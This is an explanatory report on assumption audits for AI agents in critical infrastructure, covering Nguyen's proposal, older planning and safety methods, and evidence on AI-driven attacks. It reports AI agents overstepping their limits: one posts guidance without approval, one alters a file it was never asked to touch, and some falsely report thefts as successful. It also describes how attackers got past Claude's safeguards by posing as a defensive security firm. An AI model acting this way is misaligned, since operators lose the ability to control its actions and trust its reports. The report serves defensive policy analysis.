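# Assumption audits for AI agents in critical infrastructure

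## What is an assumption audit, and what is it meant to test?

An assumption audit is a review in which an organisation writes down the assumptions behind its security and oversight, tests whether each still holds, and records the results. The current proposal dates from spring 2026, when Vinh Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* urged companies and the US government to examine their old security assumptions as they bring AI agents into their work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools and accounts. For example, an agent might read a fault report, log in to a maintenance system, work out a repair and order the part without a person directing each step.

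Suppose a water company requires approval for every change to the settings on its chlorine pumps. For years, one engineer read all the requests, and a few times a year she called the sender because the numbers looked wrong for the season. Then the IT department, to clear a backlog, set up a rule that approves routine requests automatically. The log still shows an approval for every change, but no one reads the routine requests anymore, even though nobody at the company decided that it could do without that check.

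An assumption here is a statement about the world that must be true for a control or a plan to work, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A control is a measure to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a lock, a password or an approval step. The water company's approval step depends on the assumption that somebody who understands the plant reads each request. That was true when the company set up the step but stopped being true the day the automatic rule went live, which makes it a lapsed assumption. A threat model is an organisation's account of who or what might harm it, how, and with what resources. If the water company leaves skilled foreign hackers out of its threat model because it is too small to be worth their time, part of its defence depends on a guess about what their time costs.

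Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, including power, water, health care, finance and communications. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that work physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Mistakes in OT can be hard to undo. For example, a water company cannot recall water that its customers have already drunk. A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses instead of a person. The automatic approval rule has one because it must log in to an account to mark a request as approved.

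### Nguyen's proposal

Nguyen is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and spent decades at the National Security Agency (NSA), where he was the first chief responsible AI officer. His article mentions events of April 2026, and a partial reprint, Homeland Security News Wire's *Scaling Intelligence*, is dated 22 May, so the original appeared between the two. The think tank's profile page, *Vinh Nguyen*, also lists him as a senior technical advisor to the AI company Anthropic and as the founder of a firm that advises boards on AI. Two of his main pieces of evidence are Anthropic's disclosures, and his main recommendation is addressed to boards. These connections are reasons to look for evidence from other sources, though they don't make him wrong.

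Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) had already warned in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that advances in AI threaten to invalidate the assumptions beneath the US defence architecture, which planners designed before capable machine intelligence existed. Nguyen applies this idea to cybersecurity. He writes that the field rested on three assumptions for thirty years: that a sophisticated attack would always cost a great deal, that identity systems designed for people would also work for anything else that needed an account, and that no consequential decision would go through without a person's judgement.

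On expense, he argues that a motivated individual with a leading AI model can now do what once required an intelligence service. He points to Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that Chinese state-sponsored operators had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, with the AI performing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. He also cites the company's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across the major operating systems and browsers, and a count by the security firm CrowdStrike showing that intrusions linked to China rose by 38 per cent in 2025. He calls that tempo impractical without AI, but this is an inference, because a larger human workforce would produce the same rise. He acknowledges that defenders gain as well, since Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox in a single evaluation.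 But an attacker needs only one way in, and organisations still patch and buy software at a human pace.

Later evidence suggests that speed and volume deserve as much attention as price. On 30 November 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, warned that it had responded to many incidents in which attackers used AI agents, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA found the techniques and the targeted vulnerabilities had not changed, but attackers could try more of them, faster, against more organisations.

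On identity, Nguyen argues that designers of credentials and access controls assumed, without saying so, that an identity belongs to a person. Non-human identities now substantially outnumber human ones. An access system can confirm that an agent logged in with a valid account, but it was not built to verify that the agent's actions match the intent of the person who dispatched it. In his example, an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect guidance to an internal forum in March 2026 without its operator's approval. A second employee acted on the guidance and posted sensitive data, which was exposed for nearly two hours. The case fits the identity heading only loosely, because nothing in his account suggests that anyone mistook the agent for someone else.

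His third assumption concerns people who catch trouble by paying attention, such as an analyst who stops over a strange log entry or an engineer who wonders why a machine is acting up. He says nobody planned for them to serve as a control; damage just spread slowly enough for people to respond. Organisations are now automating reviews, approvals and the separation of duties (the rule that whoever requests an action may not also approve it), and he thinks most do so by default rather than deliberately. He gives no figures and names no organisations. His examples are things a firm or an agency "may find", such as a change-approval process that was automated two years ago without any governance decision, or a federal system whose authority to operate (the formal permission to run it) presumed close security scrutiny, but where that scrutiny is now a dashboard no one is required to read.

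Nguyen argues that these assumptions lapsed because no one had the job of revisiting them, not because anyone made a bad decision. This explains some of his cases better than others. AI developers brought down the cost of an attack, and no committee at a water company could have prevented that. But having no one responsible for the assumption does explain why the company kept planning as though the cost hadn't changed. The explanation fits the automated approval step much better, because the company itself removed the human reader, and someone responsible for checking the assumption might have objected in time.

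Under the proposal, each company would keep a written register of the security assumptions its current AI deployments depend on, based on input from the people closest to the systems. The board's risk committee would review the register every year and update it whenever an assumption was found to no longer hold. The suggested template is the readiness assessments some companies have carried out for post-quantum cryptography, in which they look for encryption that a future quantum computer could break.

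In government, he wants the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) to take the lead. Congress created the office in 2021 to be the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity (MeriTalk, *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). ONCD would work with CISA and the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to produce, within six months, an inventory of the assumptions that federal civilian and critical infrastructure systems rely on. The director's statutory duties are to advise and coordinate (Lawfare, *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, 2021), so ONCD can probably compile the inventory but can't make anyone act on it.

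Nguyen presents these audits as a condition for deploying AI widely, and he expects executives to resist them as overhead. He responds partly by appealing to competition with China, which is embedding AI across its security and governance apparatus without stopping for such audits. He thinks an open society can examine itself in ways that a closed one cannot, but concedes that this is an advantage only if American institutions do it.

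### One control, four reviews

Organisations already pay for several kinds of security review, so a manager might reasonably ask why they need another. The water company's approval step is a useful example for comparing them.

A compliance auditor checks whether the company has the controls that a law, standard or contract requires. For example, if a rule says somebody must approve changes to pump settings, she might check forty change records from the past year for an approval. If all forty have one, the company passes, even if the approver was an AI agent, unless the rule specifies a human. The rule may not specify one because its drafters never imagined any other kind of approver.

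A penetration test is a staged break-in. The company hires testers to get an unauthorised setting onto a pump controller, and they try to steal an engineer's password, forge a request or bypass the approval system. They may happen to notice that a well-formed request goes through without anyone reading it. But testers have a limited scope and a deadline. If they never gain access to an account that can submit requests, they will report that the defences held, and the company will not learn that nobody reads the requests.

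In a risk assessment, analysts estimate how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. For a wrong chlorine setting, they would probably rate the harm high and the likelihood low, since ten years of records show no such event. But the engineer was reading the requests during those ten years, so the estimate depends on the old assumption even though it appears to rest only on data.

In an assumption audit, the auditors first identify what must be true for the approval to be worth anything. Someone must read the request, know the plant well enough to recognise a bad one, and have the time to check it and the authority to refuse it. The auditors can then check system logs to see whether anyone opened the last hundred requests, and for how long. They can also arrange with the plant's managers to send a harmless but plainly wrong request, blocked from reaching the pumps, and see whether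 anyone stops it. If nobody does, the auditors record that the assumption no longer holds, roughly when it stopped holding, and what the company plans to do about it. The company might have someone review chlorine changes again, add an automatic limit on the dose, or accept the risk and have a named manager sign for it.

In practice, these reviews overlap. A thoughtful risk analyst would also ask about the reader, and a compliance auditor with a well-drafted rule would notice her absence. One weakness of an assumption audit is that the auditors can test only what they think to list, whereas a penetration tester may stumble on a failure that nobody had imagined. It makes sense to use the audit to correct what goes into the other reviews, so that the risk analyst, for instance, stops relying on ten years of records from a process that no longer exists.

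### Were the assumptions never written down?

Nguyen overstates the history in saying that the three assumptions were so embedded that they "were never written down". Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a manufacturer that wants a firewall certified must submit a specification called a security target. It lists the threats that the firewall should withstand and the manufacturer's assumptions about the place where customers will use it. Typical assumptions are that the device sits in a physically protected room and that its administrators are trained and trustworthy.

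Evaluators also rate the "attack potential" that a product can resist, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment an attack would need. A certificate for resistance to attackers of basic potential is therefore partly a written statement about how much effort an attack takes. Similarly, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to risk assessment tells analysts to identify their assumptions before they start.

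The Common Criteria do not provide for testing the environmental assumptions. Evaluators treat them as true when they examine the product, and the customer has to make them true at its own site. The certificate does not require the customer to check them again later. Suppose that, five years on, the customer gives an AI agent the firewall's administrator account. The security target still includes the assumption that administrators are trained and trustworthy, but that assumption was written for people, and it is unclear what would make it true of software.

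Nguyen's complaint is therefore still valid, but narrower. Specialists have written down many assumptions about particular products, but they have neglected to test them, revisit them and gather them for a whole organisation, for which nobody wrote a security target. An auditor should start by collecting the assumptions already recorded in product specifications and old risk assessments. The auditor would still need to interview staff, because no manufacturer knew about the engineer who phoned people when the numbers looked wrong.

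### Two further assumptions

Nguyen's list was meant for cybersecurity in general. For AI agents in critical infrastructure, it needs two more assumptions: that agents stay within the task and systems their operators gave them, and that physical control systems are separate from other networks and behave predictably.

The Meta episode points to the need for an entry on agents and their tasks, and US agencies have since named the problem. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title follows an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The guidance defines an SI agent as a system that can act autonomously toward a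 specified goal, so the label alone is not evidence of superhuman ability. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the means of human oversight.

"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) contrasts a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. Prompt injection, in which someone gets an agent to follow their instructions by planting text in material it reads, does not count as the primary cause of a control incident, because an adversary gave the instruction.

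An agent that departs from its task in this way may hold a valid credential and work for a legitimate operator, with no attacker involved. In that case, the cost of an attack is irrelevant. The problem overlaps with Nguyen's complaint that access systems cannot match an agent's actions to its operator's intent, but it needs a different remedy from identity problems, because a better credential shows who sent the agent without keeping it to its task. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and they say only that the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. An infrastructure operator would therefore have to work out for itself which of its agents could cause such an incident and how it would notice.

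The addition about physical systems is simpler to justify. Nguyen wants the federal inventory to cover critical infrastructure, but the failures he describes all involve information systems: stolen or exposed data, flawed software and unread dashboards. The National Law Review lists unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, the devices that turn a signal into movement, such as the motor on a valve, among the agencies' examples of control incidents. At the water company, an unread request can alter the chlorine in the water only if there is a path from the approval system to the dosing pumps and the pumps' controllers accept any setting they receive. Plant engineers can find out whether both conditions hold, but an auditor who worked only from Nguyen's three assumptions would have no particular reason to ask them.

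## What earlier methods does it draw on, and do they work?

Military planners, intelligence analysts and safety engineers have long had to look for unstated assumptions in plans and designs, and each profession has its own way of finding them. Nguyen names only the post-quantum readiness assessment as a template, but much of an assumption audit, including its vocabulary, more closely resembles these older methods.

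### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, a US research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the Army as the Cold War ended. Army planners had been projecting current trends forward to a most likely future, which made little sense once the Soviet Union fell apart and no single future looked likely. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed in *Assumption-Based Planning* that planners start instead from the assumptions already in their plans, which they could know.

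The planners start with an existing plan, ideally a written one whose authors can still be interviewed. For each thing the organisation intends to do, they work out what would have to be true for that to be the right choice. An army that plans to stress attack over defence, for example, must believe something about the enemy or its own strengths that makes attacking sensible. The planners keep the assumptions whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar's 2002 book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these assumptions load-bearing.

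The planners then choose how far ahead to look, and consider whether any plausible event within that period would break each assumption. They don't have to predict the event or estimate its probability. For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, they define signposts, which are observable events showing that it is failing or about to fail. They also plan shaping actions, which usually help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails. Dewar's example is a dinner date that depends on an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand about borrowing theirs is a hedging action.

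At the water company, the load-bearing assumption is that someone who knows the plant reads each request. Approvals that arrive within seconds of the request would be a signpost that this assumption may be failing. As a shaping action, the company could cut the number of requests so that the engineer has time to read them. As a hedging action, it could limit the dose the pumps can deliver, whatever setting is approved.

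Dewar and colleagues examined a draft doctrine, AirLand Battle-Future, for the Army. They read the documents, interviewed the officers who wrote them and agreed with those officers on a list of 23 assumptions, of which 15 were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit. Of the nine examples they published, they thought only the implicit ones were arguably important, meaning that the doctrine would have to change if they failed. One of these was that the United States would have at least rough parity in long-range weapons. Nine examples are too few to prove much, but they support the case for interviewing staff as well as reading documents.

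Dewar and colleagues also distinguish assumptions that people have failed to notice from those they have suppressed. The doctrine was based on the assumption that the United States would still have a separate Army in fifteen years, which an Army planning office would find awkward to question. A manager who has just automated the reading of requests may be equally reluctant to write down that the approval step depended on a person reading them.

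### The Key Assumptions Check and the premortem

Intelligence analysts usually start from a judgement, such as that a foreign government will not invade its neighbour. The Key Assumptions Check is one of their structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for exposing their reasoning and countering common biases. US agencies have used these techniques more since misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war.

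In a key assumptions check, a group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions behind a draft judgement and criticises each one. In the version described in IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which takes its steps from a 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson, the group sorts the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. The group then refines the list, and the analysts can see which parts of their judgement lack support. Analysts use a separate technique to monitor the assumptions afterwards, agreeing in advance on observable signs of change and reviewing them periodically.

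A premortem is useful when people have doubts they would rather not voice. In the version that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed, and members write down plausible reasons. Klein (2007) argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that this makes it safe for knowledgeable dissenters to speak up. At the water company, the manager might tell staff to imagine that it is next August and the town has been drinking over-chlorinated water for two days. A technician who would never have objected to the automatic approval rule in a meeting could then suggest it as the cause.

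### Safety indicators and safety cases

In dangerous industries, engineers also inspect the plant itself. On an oil rig, a crew needs a written permit before opening a pipe, and someone must first isolate that section so that it holds no pressure. Liberty, in *The Real AI Risks are the Assumptions We Stop Challenging*, describes a job for which the permit and isolation certificates were complete. Before starting, the team walked along the line to compare the equipment with the drawings and found that someone had isolated the wrong system. If they had relied on the paperwork, they might have opened a live high-pressure system. Liberty, who spent more than 17 years in such operations before moving into cybersecurity, counts this as a success for the permit system because the walk was part of it.

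Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapted RAND's method to engineered systems in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015). She starts with the assumptions designers relied on when they judged a system safe. For each assumption, engineers devise a check that would show it weakening, and decide who will make the check, how often, and what to do if the assumption fails. This monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

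Her earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World*, gives an example of such an assumption. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Its designers required it to work for two aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots because they assumed that no commercial aircraft would fly faster than 600 knots. If an airline ordered a faster aircraft, safety engineers would know years before it flew that the assumption would stop holding. Many companies instead count leaks, injuries or near misses, but those counts rise only after something has started to go wrong, and the water company's ten clean years have the same weakness.

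A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain has required one for each offshore oil installation since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people. The writers start with a claim, such as "harmful chlorine settings do not reach the pumps", and divide it into smaller claims that they can support with test results, records or analysis. They should also list the assumptions the argument depends on. A regulator or senior manager then accepts or rejects the document.

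Developers typically write a safety case before a system goes into use and seldom update it afterwards, which suits AI models poorly because their tools and abilities change every few months. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed linking the claims in a safety case to measurements that developers keep taking after release, an idea borrowed from work on self-driving cars. When a measurement crosses a set threshold, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether the argument still holds. The paper demonstrates this on a template for arguing that a model's hacking abilities pose an acceptable risk. The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but not that the approach prevents harm.

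The European Union adopted a simpler version of the principle in its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code agree to update their risk report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. Giving the model new tools could do this. But the duty applies to the developer, and a water company that connects the model to its maintenance system would need its own argument, including its own assumptions about who monitors the model.

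### The post-quantum inventory

Quantum computers threaten public-key encryption, which protects most of today's communications. NIST published replacement standards in August 2024, but an organisation must know where it uses the vulnerable algorithms before it can replace them. SandboxAQ's *Cryptographic Risk AI* therefore puts discovery before replacement. SandboxAQ sells tools for this work, but the order is hard to dispute.

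To make a post-quantum inventory, staff scan networks, software and digital certificates for vulnerable algorithms, and ask suppliers about products they cannot scan. For each use, they record the algorithm, what it protects and how long the data must stay secret, so they can decide what to replace first. In November 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to submit such an inventory every year until 2035.

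Nguyen calls an assumption audit the same exercise applied more broadly, and in several ways it is. Engineers reasonably assumed that nobody could break these algorithms and built that assumption into thousands of systems. Progress elsewhere may make the assumption false at a date nobody can predict, just as an AI developer can lower the cost of attacking a water company. The finished documents would also look similar, listing the dependencies, who is responsible for each, and the order in which to deal with them.

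The comparison doesn't hold for the search. Software can read the name of a digital certificate's algorithm from the certificate itself, but the water company has no file recording that its approval step depended on one engineer's attention. Software could find every automatic approval rule and every non-human identity, which would give the auditors a place to start asking questions, but it couldn't identify which rule had removed a check that the plant needed.

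Post-quantum planners also know which algorithms to look for and have standard replacements for them, but an auditor who finds that nobody reads the chlorine requests has no published standard for fixing that. If a company gives the audit to its post-quantum inventory team, with the same software and a similar deadline, it will probably get a good list of accounts and automated workflows but learn little about which problems its staff had been catching informally.

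Writing everything down also creates a risk. The specialist website PostQuantum warns that attackers can use a cryptographic inventory as a ranked list of targets, and says that almost none of the regulators asking for one explain how to protect it. An assumption register could be riskier. An attacker would still need a quantum computer to exploit an inventory entry about a vulnerable algorithm, but could immediately exploit a register entry recording that nobody reads routine changes to the chlorine dose.

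### Evidence that people think differently

Researchers have mostly studied what people write or believe during such exercises. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined what people record when they have to list assumptions. In STRIDE, software designers consider six kinds of threat to a system, including spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and tampering with data. Van Landuyt and Joosen classified the 640 assumptions in 96 analyses of the same online document service, 91 by master's students and five by experts.

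About 59 per cent of the assumptions ruled out a threat, as did 74 per cent of those written by experts. The writer explained how the assumption affected the analysis in only about 30 per cent of cases. When an assumption no longer holds, someone must reconsider every threat it excluded, and without a record nobody knows which threats those were. Only about 9 per cent of the assumptions referred to the attacker, even indirectly. This gives Nguyen some support, since people seem to leave their beliefs about what attackers can do unwritten even when they are deliberately listing their assumptions.

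Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 6.5 per cent of the students' assumptions implausible, and 23 of the 91 students had written at least one of these. One student assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although they reveal who has received and read a document. The researchers found no discernible relationship between how many assumptions people listed and how many threats they found, so a long register does not by itself show that an audit was thorough. Most of the participants were students working on paper for two and a half hours, and experienced engineers with more time might do better. The study was purely descriptive and had no comparison group that worked without listing assumptions.

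Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared methods by assigning 178 university students to one of five conditions for evaluating a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to the summary in *The premortem*, a page on Jason Collins's website, students who imagined that the plan had failed (the premortem group) lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Confidence also rose most in the premortem group when the students went on to propose solutions, so it is unclear how much of their doubt lasted.

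People can also identify a problem without changing the plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members, that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 distinct reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent those failures. A common worry was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet few teams simplified their designs. A water company could likewise produce an excellent register and still keep the automatic approval rule.

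The intelligence agencies have used structured techniques long enough to have studied them properly, but they mostly haven't. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found from interviews in 2014 that none of the agencies they asked about routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. They also ran a pilot study of a limited sample of intelligence publications, in which the minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others.

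The techniques may not be why these papers cover more possibilities. Some offices reportedly use them especially on hard issues for senior readers, and such papers might cover more possibilities anyway. Artner and colleagues also point out that a reviewer may be unable to tell from a finished paper whether its authors did an assumptions check, which makes this technique particularly hard to assess.

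Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, evaluated twelve core techniques by reviewing a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy (assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view) and the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts test several explanations against the same evidence. The Key Assumptions Check is not among them, so its value is unproven, though it may still work.

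Coulthart also found that face-to-face collaboration made people less creative, which he confirmed in an experiment with 21 graduate students. Conflict, however, tended to improve the quality of analysis. Auditors might therefore have staff write their lists alone before meeting to argue about them.

Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and a third of them said they never used the techniques. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed had said that many analysts find them too slow. But in Coulthart's survey, analysts under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them. Use was associated with training and with believing the techniques were valuable. If executives are like analysts, those who dismiss an assumption audit as overhead may do so more because they doubt its value than because it takes time, and there are some grounds for that doubt.

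### Evidence that fewer failures follow

Some experiments come closer to measuring outcomes by testing whether people reach better conclusions. Artner and colleagues describe the results as mixed. The Joint Military Intelligence College published two controlled experiments in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing made analysts markedly more accurate in one and had little effect in the other. A 2004 Mitre Corporation experiment found that the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) only among people with no professional intelligence background, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve the work of experienced staff.

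Other studies suggest that an exercise can do harm. Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate, though defenders of the technique reply that intelligence agencies use it to explore possible futures, not to predict one. Artner and colleagues also cite research in which devil's advocacy sometimes left people more confident in the view they already held, although Coulthart judged the same technique favourably. In support of structured methods, they cite a 2009 article by Sundri Khalsa, a Marine Corps intelligence expert, who drew on studies from fields including medicine and oil exploration to argue that combining such methods with intuition improves results. Few of those studies dealt with the techniques that intelligence agencies use.

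Dewar and colleagues at RAND wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and that even following one plan for years would not prove it without a competing plan for comparison. They proposed to judge their method by whether planners found it useful, and by that test they called it a success. Dewar later reported that its users included a small specialty shop, a Fortune 100 company and a large water district, but conceded that it is difficult to count the surprises the method has prevented.

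Dewar's best commercial example is a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. When his team pointed this out, the head of planning was taken aback and agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar claims only that the company was not entirely surprised, and he was assessing a method he had helped invent.

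The case for an assumption audit is stronger where it includes a direct test. Liberty's colleagues could tell without a controlled trial that someone had isolated the wrong system, and the water company can learn just as directly from its logs that nobody has opened the last hundred requests. It is much less certain that a group will think of the assumptions most worth testing, or that managers will act on the results.

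Serious accidents are too rare for a water company to learn much by counting them. Researchers could instead, for example, recruit forty similar water companies, choose twenty at random to carry out an audit, and six months later send all forty the same harmless but plainly wrong requests. If staff at the audited companies stopped more of the requests, that would be better evidence that audits work than a longer list of assumptions or a drop in confidence.

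## Are sophisticated attacks still expensive, rare and slow?

Many small organisations have had weak security for years without suffering a serious attack, and the likeliest reason is that attacking them did not pay. An attacker who wants money has cause to attack a target only when

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attempt. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest target worth attacking, which is c ÷ p.

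As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attempt on a small utility succeeds 2 per cent of the time and costs $5,000, mostly for a skilled person's time. The attacker needs fifty attempts on average, or $250,000, for each success, so attacking a target worth less than that loses money. If software can do the same work for $50, the threshold falls to $2,500, and the utility may now be worth attacking even though its defences are no worse. To restore the old threshold, it would have to cut the attacker's chance of success a hundredfold, to 0.02 per cent.

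Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made a similar economic argument in 2011 to explain why most internet users came to no harm despite careless habits. An attacker who knew the names of people's pets might get into an occasional bank account, but finding out a million of those names would cost more than the accounts would yield. The argument depends on the cost of researching each victim, which AI agents reduce.

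The inequality is incomplete, since a government that wants to be able to shut off a city's water doesn't measure V in dollars, and criminals also consider the risk of arrest. Skilled attackers may also lack the time to attack every profitable target, so they start with the most valuable and might have left alone a water company that was worth attacking. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that agents remove this protection too. Computing time is cheap enough for attackers to search any organisation's custom software, forgotten web addresses and old versions of its website.

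Organisations often rely, without noticing, on sophisticated attacks being expensive, rare and slow. Some leave skilled attackers out of their threat model because they consider themselves too small or obscure to be a target. Others guard their most important systems closely but neglect an old supplier portal, assuming no intruder would spend a week on it. Many take weeks to install security updates, assuming attackers also need time to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack.

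### From an espionage campaign to a free tool

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored operators got past Claude's safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Their roughly thirty targets included financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the work to the AI, but people still set the objectives, reviewed the results and stepped in at key decisions. The company said the attackers succeeded in a "small number of cases", according to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*.

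A later case better supports Nguyen's claim that one motivated individual can now do the work of an intelligence service. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and reached 400 million records. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's Claude Code generated and ran about three-quarters of the commands used to control the compromised computers. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data and choose the next targets. The attacker also found ways around Claude's repeated questions about whether the work was authorised.

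Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then gave reason to think that knowledge of unfixed flaws, once scarce, might become plentiful. The Straits Times reports that the model found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in its first month. That number doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. Software makers can also repair flaws that a model finds for them, as Mozilla did.

ARTEX, the tool that US agencies warned about in late 2026, runs on whichever outside AI model its operator connects. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. A user called Autumn-27 published it on 26 July on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for use in authorised penetration tests. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers took it up within weeks. Autumn-27 closed the project in October, after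 the security firm CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a breach at a South Korean finance company, but by then other users had made more than 12,000 copies.

On 13 November, the FBI warned that some attackers using ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks, had gone from initial targeting to privileged access, such as an administrator's, in under three hours. The bureau thinks people with minimal technical expertise can use the tool to attack several targets at once, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The affected sectors include energy and health care.

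Some of the victim counts are easy to misread. A group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX in a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas within a cloud service. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the compromise gave access to that many tenants. But attempted sign-ins can fail, so the figure doesn't measure how many customers' systems the group compromised.

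CrowdStrike found that another group linked to China had used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key decisions. The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breaches, whereas Help Net Security reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity at nine organisations after the initial break-in. The two outlets may be counting different stages of an attack.

### What one campaign cost

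The closest thing to a measured value of c comes from the security company Check Point. The operators of ten ARTEX servers had left their databases exposed, so the company's researchers could read the operators' instructions and see what the agents did next.

From 14 to 29 October, one operator used two of these systems to attack ten services that sign iPhone apps outside Apple's official channels, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). The operator mostly asked how things were going and which target was closest to being breached. The agents obtained more than 300 signing certificates with their passwords. Three of these passed every check and could sign any iPhone app. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports Check Point's estimate that the AI models cost $700 to $1,500. That is $70 to $150 per target,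 or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

Check Point, which sells security products, calculated its estimate by multiplying about 36 billion tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) by the list price of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The estimate leaves out servers, the operator's time and any earlier campaigns that failed. The victims were grey-market businesses, which may have been easier to break into than a power company. Even at five times the upper estimate, two weeks of work against ten targets would cost $7,500, probably less than a small team of skilled people would charge.

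A second operator gave the agents 292 targets and told them to steal cryptocurrency. Over four days, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 security findings, but the operator earned nothing. The agents sometimes reported a successful theft because a server had returned a "success" response when no money had moved. They processed 167.5 million tokens, which would have cost less than $10 at the first campaign's average price, but even an attack that cheap loses money if p is zero.

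An unprofitable attack can still hurt its victim. During the cryptocurrency campaign, an agent found credentials that let it alter files on a service that distributed iPhone apps. It changed one file, although the operator had not specifically asked it to, and someone later restored the original. At a water company, the harm from a similar change would depend on what the file controlled.

Developers' safeguards do not necessarily make these attacks much more expensive. When Anthropic's Opus 5.5 blocked some instructions, the operator switched to a more permissive Chinese model. Some attackers don't pay for their models. Amazon found a campaign that used stolen keys to AI services to cover the cost of searching for more keys, Greig reports. Google's incident responders saw thieves run up more than $100,000 of charges on a victim's account in one day, according to Help Net Security's *Google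 finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

None of this shows how far c has fallen, because there is no agreed earlier figure. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that estimates of an offensive operation's cost vary by a factor of a million. An auditor can reasonably conclude that some attacks are now cheap, but not that AI has made attacks in general a hundred times cheaper.

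### Familiar weaknesses and more attempts

In its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA found that attackers were using familiar techniques faster and more widely. Agentic offensive frameworks, such as ARTEX, are software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. The campaigns Check Point studied fit CISA's finding. Their agents often exploited weak passwords, missing access checks and sensitive data left in public files. Google's researchers likewise consider current use of the tools unsophisticated but effective.

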